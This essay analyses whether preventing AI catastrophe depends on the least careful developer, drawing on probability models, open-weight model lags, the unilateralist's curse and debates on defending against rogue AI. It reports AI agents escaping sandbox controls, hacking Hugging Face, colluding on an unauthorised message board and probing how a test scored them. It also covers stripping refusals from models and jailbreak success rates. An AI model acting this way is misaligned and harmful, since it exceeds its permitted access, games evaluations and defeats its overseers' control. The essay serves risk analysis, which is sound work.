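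**Some harms add up gradually.** In the same survey, inequality and unemployment, concentration of power, and environmental harm each had a probability of catastrophic harm above 10 percent even after practical mitigations. So did dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The first three build up gradually, unlike the harm from an escaped system. As AI replaces workers, for instance, their threat to stop working loses its force, which weakens one of the checks that keep power spread out.

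No single developer causes the slow harms alone. A careful developer with a large market share can slow them noticeably, while a small careless one adds little to the total, as Monaco adds little to global emissions. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, Bengio lists large-scale manipulation of public opinion among potentially catastrophic events, along with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The harm from manipulation probably also depends on the total, whereas a biological weapon may need only one user. Free riding is the main difficulty with the slow harms.

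### From the least careful developer to the chance of a failure

Suppose that one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the strongest case for calling prevention a weakest-link good. Every developer's care still matters, because in practice each has some chance of failing and so adds to the chance that somebody does. The least careful developer would be the only one that mattered if everyone knew in advance who was going to fail.

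Let p₁ be the probability that the first of n developers causes a catastrophe during some period, p₂ the probability for the next, and so on. If the failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure tells us nothing about another's, the probability that all of them avoid a catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of avoiding one. The probability P of at least one failure is therefore

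P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Take an invented group of ten developers. Nine are careful, with a 0.1 percent risk each, and one is careless, with a 10 percent risk. The table shows the chance of at least one failure:

| Change | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.8% |
| All nine careful developers halve their risks | 10.4% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 5.9% |
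| All nine careful developers cut their risks to zero | 10.0% |
| The careless developer cuts its risk to zero | 0.9% |

The careless developer accounts for most of the risk, as the weakest-link view predicts. If it halves its own risk, the total falls by about 5 percentage points, twelve times as much as if the other nine all halved theirs. But the careful developers' efforts still reduce the total slightly, whereas under a strict minimum rule they would have no effect.

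A given reduction in risk is worth nearly the same whichever developer makes it, because P is close to the sum of the individual risks when they are small. Here that sum is 10.9 percent. If the careless developer cuts its risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, P falls by 0.099 percentage points. If one careful developer eliminates its 0.1 percent risk, P falls by 0.089 points.

The careless developer matters more because it has more risk to remove and can presumably remove it more easily. If each unit of effort halves a developer's risk, the careless developer's next unit lowers the total risk about a hundred times as much as a careful developer's. Measured by effort, AI safety looks like a weaker-link good, with a very large weight on the smallest contribution and small weights on the rest.

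If people count safety in powers of ten, the group is again roughly as safe as its least safe member. A developer scores 1 if its risk is one in ten, 2 if it is one in a hundred, and 3 if it is one in a thousand. The careful developers score 3 and the careless one scores 1, so the group scores 0.97, almost the same as its weakest member. With ten developers, the group's score can be at most one point below the lowest individual score, which happens when all ten are about equally risky. It is therefore reasonable to call this a weakest-link problem when thinking in orders of magnitude, and to say that everyone's risk counts when thinking in percentage points.

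Expert surveys of the total risk from AI don't show which developers it comes from. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. A total of 5 percent could come from ten independent developers with a risk of about 0.5 percent each, or from one developer with a 5 percent risk and nine with none. Making the riskiest developer safe would remove all of the risk in the second case but only about a tenth of it in the first.

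A careful developer might still ask whether its own risk matters beside a neighbour's much larger one. Suppose that it has a 1 percent chance of failing and can remove that risk entirely:

| Neighbour's chance of failing | Total with the 1% risk | Total without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 10% | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 50.5% | 50% | 0.5 points |
| 90% | 90.1% | 90% | 0.1 points |
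| 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

If one of two developers eliminates its own risk of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk falls by that amount multiplied by the chance that the other developer doesn't cause one. If the other developer's risk is 10 percent, the first developer's effort achieves 90 percent of the reduction it would achieve if it were the only developer. The benefit disappears completely only if the other developer is certain to fail.

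But the length of the period matters. A neighbour with a constant 10 percent yearly risk has a 65 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years and a 99.5 percent chance within fifty. A developer that removes its own 1 percent yearly risk lowers the total risk by 3.3 points over ten years and by only 0.2 points over fifty. This raises the average time until a catastrophe from a little over nine years to ten. So the value of restraint depends on whether anything will reduce the neighbour's risk in the time gained.

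The same formula can include defence. Suppose that defenders would stop nine failures in ten, whoever caused them. Each developer's effective risk would fall to a tenth of its previous level, and the total for the invented group would drop from 10.8 to 1.1 percent. This would reduce the total almost as much as eliminating the careless developer's risk, without requiring that developer's cooperation. The formula takes the number of capable developers as given, but that number and the share of failures real defenders could stop are both empirical questions.

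### When developers share their methods

Independence is a strong assumption. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in a shared method could affect many of them at once.

If ten developers each have a 1 percent risk of failure and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6 percent. If they all depend on the same method, and either all fail or none do, the chance is only 1 percent. For a given individual risk, sharing a method therefore makes a failure somewhere less likely but simultaneous failure far more likely. That is a problem if the careful developers' systems were supposed to contain the careless one's.

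A shared flaw also limits how much one developer can reduce the risk by withdrawing. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the common method has a flaw that makes every system fail, and each of the ten developers has an additional independent risk of 0.5 percent. Each developer's own risk is then about 5.5 percent, and the chance that at least one system fails is 9.6 percent. If one developer stops building, that total falls by only about 0.45 points, because the other nine still carry the common flaw. If someone finds a repair and everyone adopts it, the total falls to 4.9 percent. Finding the repair is a best-shot task, but getting everyone to adopt it depends on the most reluctant developer.

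This gives Yudkowsky and Soares's argument a form that doesn't require certainty. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that every superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and that otherwise all of them would be safe. The risk is then 50 percent whether one developer builds one or ten do, and it falls only if all ten refrain. So the strict weakest-link rule holds if failure is certain, and it also holds at much lower probabilities if all developers would succeed or fail together.

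When the risks from different developers are partly dependent, how much one developer can reduce the total risk by stopping depends on its methods. A developer with better methods than its rivals adds some risk that it alone can remove. One that copies its rivals would remove little risk by stopping while they continue.

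## How many developers could cause a catastrophe, and is the number growing?

The combined risk depends on how many developers there are as well as how careful each one is. Suppose each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of going ahead with something dangerous when it should not. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 percent with five developers, 18 percent with twenty and 63 percent with a hundred. To keep the total near 5 percent with a hundred developers, each one's chance would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, a twentieth of the original.

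### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several parties who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows its own judgement, somebody acts more often than is good for the group, even if none of them is reckless.

Suppose five laboratories can each build and release the same system. Each estimates the net benefit to the world and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. The laboratories make honest errors, so some estimates are too high and some too low. One positive estimate is enough for a release, so the most optimistic laboratory decides for all five, and the highest of five estimates is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone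 else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose the true value of a release is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each laboratory's error in estimating it follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one when its error is above +1, which happens 15.9 percent of the time.

| How the decision is made | A harmful release happens | A beneficial release doesn't |
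|---|---|---|
| One laboratory decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Any of five may act on an estimate above 0 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any of five may act on an estimate above 1.14 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| Majority vote of the five | 3.1% | 3.1% |

Five laboratories together have more information than one, but they make worse decisions if each acts on its own estimate. They can correct for this without communicating if each requires a higher estimate before acting (the best threshold in this example is 1.14). Voting works better than raising the threshold because it uses all five estimates.

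The published version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes a rule that would discourage parties from acting alone in such cases. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede the historical record does not support this rule. That is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it has less force for irreversible actions, because the historical record includes only mistakes that people survived.

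The model also assumes, generously, that developers care only about the common good. A laboratory that would profit from a release may accept some harm to others. If each of the five developers went ahead whenever its estimate was above −0.5, the chance of a harmful release would rise from 58 to 84 percent.

### The few who would do harm on purpose

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, for example by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have monitored everyone who had those materials. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. He leaves open whether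 the hypothesis is true.

The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would cause mass destruction if they could, even if doing so harmed them. If that fraction is one in a million and a thousand people have the means, the chance that at least one of them would use it is 0.1 percent. With a million people, the chance is 63 percent, and with ten million, at least one almost certainly would. Screening and supervision can reduce the risk from a thousand laboratory employees, but there is no comparable way to screen ten million people who own a suitable computer.

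Some of the other dangers Bostrom describes don't depend on large numbers of actors. Two powerful states are enough to cause a catastrophe if each sees an advantage in striking first. Having few developers therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though having many makes both honest mistakes and deliberate harm more likely.

### Who can train the most capable models?

Few organisations can train a model at the frontier, because training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. The Grok 4 figure is 24 times the GPT-4 figure, but Epoch AI labels it speculative, and its estimate for GPT-5 is much lower, at 6.6 × 10²⁵. Its estimates for the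 leading Chinese models of 2025 and early 2026 that anyone can download range from 4 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴. For Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba kept private, it gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁵.

A few companies design and make the chips that do this arithmetic. Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones, Google designs its own with Broadcom's help, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) gives speeds of 35 quadrillion operations a second for Nvidia's Rubin chip in dense workloads and 2 quadrillion at low precision for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT.

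Ownership of the machines is also lopsided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Newly added capacity doubles every nine months. Spending has grown more slowly. According to an earlier issue (Epoch AI, 2026), the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out, doubling roughly every year and a half.

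A follower needs far fewer chips than a leader. The Ascend 950DT does 1 quadrillion operations a second at the somewhat higher precision that developers can use for training. Running nonstop at full speed, about 2,200 of these chips could match in a month the training run of Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026. Matching Grok 4's run in the same time would take about 190,000. Real runs are slower and need more chips, and the failed experiments before them take still more computing. Even so, many companies and governments could afford a few thousand chips, while only a handful could assemble a few hundred thousand.

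### How far behind are published models?

Most Chinese developers and some American ones publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, so their lag behind the most advanced models is roughly how long only a few developers control a new capability.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It uses 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, one of which involves a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's US government counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested the same leading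 model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, on both general ability and hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* evaluates its successor, GLM-5.3, on a version of Epoch AI's index restricted to hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between the publication of a model's weights and the first public release of a closed model with the same score.

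| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
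| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

Some of the spread comes from timing. The lag is shortest on the day a model is published, then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one.

Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On the other hand, the newsletter Interconnects notes that both Epoch AI and CAISI test models in simple, standardised setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. Raschka points out that a company may have a stronger model in private for months before releasing it, so the time since a capability first existed may be longer than any of these figures.

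The evidence doesn't show a steady trend. AISI had earlier measured a lag on hacking of six to ten months for most of 2025, so that gap had narrowed by July 2026. Epoch AI, however, found that the general gap had widened slightly. Tom's Hardware reported that the general gap might reach nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy. Overall, published models appear to have trailed by two to ten months since early 2025.

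Large advances at the frontier have also spread quickly. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at building working cyberattacks that the company gave access only to selected defenders. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic used known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced complete attacks in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but others also found GLM-5.3 unusually strong. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open-weight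 model.

Not all other developers caught up so quickly. When AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same set of Chrome flaws, it scored 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How fast does a given capability get cheaper?

The answer varies enormously with the models chosen for comparison. Epoch AI's table gives both a capability score and an estimate of training computation for some models, so we can look for a later model that scores about as well as an earlier one and see how much less it used:

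| Earlier model (score) | Later model (score) | Reduction in computation | Time between them | Same rate over a full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | GLM-4.7 (145) | 7.5 times | 10 months | 12 times |
| GPT-5 (150) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 11 times | 6 months | 170 times |
| Grok 4 (147) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 86 times | 7 months | Over 3,000 times |

The largest figure in the last column is not credible. The scores are uncertain by several points, and Epoch AI calls its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The bigger problem is that the pairs compare developers as well as dates. Grok 4 used far more computation than other models with similar scores, so a competitor that used less appears to show a major technical advance.

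A follower also saves money because somebody else has already shown what works. It may train its model on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Many people think Chinese laboratories have relied on it heavily, though several deny it. Comparisons of this kind therefore measure the cost of catching up with a known capability and don't show that developing a new one will be cheap.

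Running models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far.

If these patterns hold, a capability that starts with one or two companies reaches anyone with a good server in about half a year and anyone with a good home computer in about a year. The number of people who can use a particular capability can therefore keep rising even if the number of frontier developers stays the same.

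### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that keeps its weights private and lets people use the model over the internet can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI explains that the company permanently loses these controls if it publishes the weights. People can then copy and share the files and run the model on their own machines, where nobody monitors its use. They can also alter the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a technique called "abliteration", and the model could still do most of its normal work.

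Withholding weights, by contrast, is reversible, since a company can publish them later. This makes release a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a permissive licence. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, but those restrictions could not stop people from getting a similar capability by downloading Z.ai's model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

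Z.ai may still have been right to publish. Defenders can use the model too, and open weights let people keep their data private and study how models work. But the decision was Z.ai's alone. If ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of choosing not to, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only about 11 percent.

Theft can have the same effect as publication. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week strangers were downloading it from file-sharing networks. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't learn how to train the next model and still needs hardware to run this one. But the thief can then run and alter the system, which is enough to make them a capable developer if the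 system is dangerous.

### Will only a few ever hold the dangerous models?

Some people find the spread of older models reassuring because they think only frontier models are dangerous and only a few companies will ever build them. Both claims could be true for a while. Chips and money are highly concentrated, and the leading group may shrink if new restrictions do push Chinese developers back nine months.

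But whether a model is dangerous may depend on what it can do rather than how it ranks against other models. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be just as useful to the amateur a year later, when better models existed and this one could run at home. The lag gives everyone else time to prepare, and after that only the preparations help. The reassurance is stronger for a danger that comes from being ahead, such as a decisive military advantage, because a developer six months behind would not have it.

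Having few developers also helps less than it seems to, because yearly risks accumulate. If each of five developers has an independent 1 percent chance of a disastrous mistake every year, the chance of at least one over a decade is about 39 percent.

### How many are there today?

The count depends on what a developer must be able to do:

| Who counts | Number in late 2026 | When this is the right count |
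|---|---|---|
| Anyone whose existing system could cause a global catastrophe | Possibly none | If today's systems are still too weak |
| Companies training models at the frontier | About 4 to 6 | If the danger lies just ahead and the leaders alone get there soon |
| Companies within about half a year of the frontier | About 10 to 15 | If others keep catching up at the present rate |
| Anyone able to run and alter a leading open-weight model | Probably thousands | If a published model becomes dangerous |

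The Singapore Consensus considers current systems too weak to cause a loss of control, which supports the first row for that risk, though not necessarily for misuse. The second row includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and perhaps xAI and Amazon. The third adds Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi, and perhaps Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax. As another rough check, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models, though having a plan is not the same as having a capable model.

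It seems reasonable to estimate that about 5 to 15 developers could build a catastrophic AI system within the next few years. This assumes that training still takes thousands of advanced chips, that no government runs a secret programme near the frontier, and that nobody steals a leading model. There is no clear sign that the number of such developers is growing. However, each time one of them publishes a better model, more people could misuse it, so the estimate holds only until somebody publishes a dangerous one.

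## Can careful developers protect the world from a careless one?

With 5 to 15 capable developers, one may well fail at some point, but the failure need not become a catastrophe if others can stop it. If defences were good enough, safety would depend mostly on whoever built the best ones, so safety would be partly a best-shot good.

### A dangerous system among stronger safe ones

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, defends this view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on the blog Windows on Theory. He argues that humanity can survive a superintelligence that doesn't follow human instructions, using Kim Jong Un's North Korea as an analogy. He says North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other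 states are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile party can do depends on its relative power.

Barak applies this to AI by treating computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Attackers use some of it, defenders use some, and the rest goes to ordinary business. Police forces and armies keep order today because they have far more resources than criminals and terrorists. AI will amplify both sides' efforts, and he expects order to last as long as the defenders' systems dominate the attackers'. He also expects safe systems to discover dangerous new technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. He therefore rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

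Barak doesn't think safety is guaranteed. He thinks we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. In the discussion that followed, he said the dominance would have to resemble that of the United States over North Korea, not over Russia.

The argument therefore depends on how large a lead the defenders need. If they need k times the attackers' resources, attackers must hold less than 1/(k + 1) of what the two sides hold together:

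| Lead the defenders need | Largest share attackers can safely hold |
|---|---|
| Equal resources | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

A criminal group that runs a published model on a few rented machines has a minute share of the world's computing power, so people might be safe from it even in the case shown in the last row. AI systems that escaped a leading company's control would be much harder to handle. If they ran on a tenth of the world's AI chips, everyone else would have at most nine times as many, and most of those would be in use for other work.

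### What Barak's critics dispute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, replied to Barak in the LessWrong discussion of *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He agrees that people might win a war against a rogue AI, even one much more capable than they are, but he thinks they would need an enormous lead to defend against some weapons.

Greenblatt's example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which immune systems might fail to recognise. He guesses that 50 experts with ten years and plenty of money could make them, and that more than 5,000 experts might be needed to keep deaths below 30 percent. Antibiotics might save people but wouldn't save most large plants. Barak thinks 5,000 defenders would have a good chance against 50 attackers. Another participant expects mirror bacteria to be too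 hard to make, and thinks people could eventually counter them. These are all guesses, and Barak says he is no expert in biology. If Greenblatt is right, though, defenders could keep deaths below 30 percent only if attackers held less than 1 percent of the two sides' combined resources.

Barak also argues that extinction is much harder to cause than mass death, and that killing 99 percent of people might take ten times the effort of killing 90 percent. Greenblatt guesses about twice the effort, and adds that most people would find little comfort in defeating an AI that had killed 90 percent of humanity.

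Another commenter expects AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years. Several of the new technologies could be lethal, and defenders would need an answer to each in time. If they had a 95 percent chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the chances were independent, they would cope with all ten only 60 percent of the time. So even if defence is a best-shot good among providers, because one laboratory's vaccine can protect everyone, it may be close to a weakest-link good across threats, because defenders must cope with every one.

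One participant in the discussion argued that careful companies will move more slowly, so the most powerful AI at any given time will probably be misaligned. Barak replied that customers want systems that follow instructions, which gives companies a commercial reason to invest in alignment. But a system that only pretends to follow instructions would also be useful until it stopped pretending, and customers can't reward companies for a difference they can't detect. The systems that seem safe might also share a hidden flaw with the dangerous one.

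### One success or a hundred

Barak points out that whether a defender has to succeed every time depends on what the defender is trying to do. People who doubt that defence can work often say that a defender always has to, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose a company's model refuses to help with weapons, but each request has a 2 percent chance of getting past the refusal. An attacker who tries 100 times has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Now suppose the company also looks for suspicious requests and has a 2 percent chance of noticing each one. An attacker who needs 100 answers to build the weapon has an 87 percent chance of being noticed, so repeated attempts now favour the defender.

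This is why Barak considers detection more important than prevention. But detection works only if somebody is watching and can act in time. Nobody watches a person who runs a published model at home, so defenders would have to notice the purchase of dangerous materials or the break-in.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Barak and Greenblatt are arguing about the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to do harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance can shift when both sides spend more, even if neither increases its spending faster than the other.

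A wall along half a border achieves little, because the enemy can cross the other half. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as useful. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have defended itself better if both sides had spent twice as much.

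They apply the same idea to "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users don't. Suppose that a program has N flaws and that one unit of effort finds one of them on average. The two sides search independently, and a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, neither more than N, the expected number of zero days S is:

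S = A × (N − D) / N

This table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides spend the same amount:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, the attacker benefits because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, but as both increase their effort, the advantage shifts to the defender, who eventually finds nearly all of them. To find one zero day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender has spent 50, 10 if the defender has spent 90, and 100 if the defender has spent 99.

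In this model, AI tools that search for flaws work like extra effort by both attackers and defenders, so better tools could make software less safe for a while and then much safer. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the short-term effect is unclear, because both sides might use similar tools and find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

The model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time, and it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although repairs take longer in practice. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method of checking that nobody has altered a file. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it in 2020. Defenders also have to cover everything an attacker might target, which seems more achievable for the flaws in one program than for every disease somebody might design.

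History gives only weak guidance. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds some reassurance in the long-run rate of deaths in conflict, which shows no clear trend. Cullen O'Keefe objects, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. A nuclear missile, for example, is much easier to launch than to stop, yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation can keep deaths low when defence is nearly impossible, but it wouldn't restrain a terrorist who expects to die or an AI system that nobody can punish.

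### Time to prepare

Even if no defences exist when a dangerous AI capability first appears, they may be ready before most people can use that capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer".

She argues that trying to keep a given capability out of most people's hands forever would be both ineffective and oppressive, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually the traces in an ordinary plot of land would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch every landowner. She recommends that societies use the buffer to prepare instead. For cyberattacks, they could train the operators of power grids and build the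 newest models into defensive software. For engineered diseases, they could stockpile protective equipment and improve vaccine production. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that societies should also reduce the harm that a given level of spread would do.

Suppose a new frontier model can guide an amateur through breaking into a hospital's network, and open-weight models catch up six months later, which is within the range of recent lags. Hospitals need 14 months to replace old equipment and train their staff.

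| What happens | Time to prepare | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals spend three months deciding what to do | 3 months | 11 months |
| Hospitals start as soon as the frontier model appears | 6 months | 8 months |
| Forecasters warn them six months before it appears | 12 months | 2 months |
| Forecasters warn them, and open-weight developers wait three more months | 15 months | None |

Toner recommends the improvements in the last two rows, better forecasts and limited delays in publication. One good forecast can warn every hospital, so forecasting is close to a best-shot good. The length of the buffer that a delay creates is a weakest-link good, because the buffer ends for everyone as soon as one developer with an equally capable model publishes.

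Some real buffers have been shorter than the one in this example, such as the gap of about four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Toner warns that several threats might arrive within a few years, or that a new technique might suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt in the same way to AI systems that escape human control.

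### One system that stops all the others

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks somebody would have to prevent careless developers from ever finishing their systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building only a weak, safe system doesn't solve this problem, because a less careful competitor will build a stronger one months later.

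He concludes that a careful developer would have to use an AI to perform a "pivotal act", one very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned system. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and that it slightly overstates how powerful the system would have to be. If a pivotal act worked, preventing a catastrophe would be a pure best-shot good, because one sufficiently careful developer would be enough, however careless the others were.

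The main difficulty, which Yudkowsky himself identifies, is that an AI able to hunt down every such chip on Earth could also kill everyone, so its makers would have to rely entirely on its alignment. They could test weaker versions, but they would get only one attempt with a system this strong. He argues that any AI powerful enough to stop every other developer is too powerful to be harmless if it goes wrong. He would still accept a system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, which shows how dangerous he thinks the alternative is.

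That comparison could mislead a less careful developer. In the earlier example, five developers together had a 39 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a decade. A developer that estimated a 10 percent chance that its pivotal act would be disastrous might feel obliged to try. If the true figure were 60 percent, the attempt would increase the danger, and the unilateralist's curse makes such a mistake more likely.

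Success would also be dangerous, because whoever could disable the chips in every country would have power over every government, and nothing in the plan would make them give it up. Other states would regard the destruction of their data centres as an attack, and some could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that suspected a rival of preparing a pivotal act would have reason to sabotage the project or race to finish its own.

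*Success without dignity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the task as a "deployment problem" of reducing the risk that somebody deploys an irrecoverably dangerous system when the technology to make powerful AI safe already exists. This description allows for less drastic measures, including the kind of defence that Barak and Toner favour.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, outsiders had to stop a leading developer's models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main model involved was an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards.

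OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, to investigate, and Greenblatt was one of the three investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents (copies of the models working on their own tasks) coordinated a hack lasting several days on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. The investigation was narrow, because OpenAI asked only for an analysis of July 7 to July 13 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

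The known damage was limited. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

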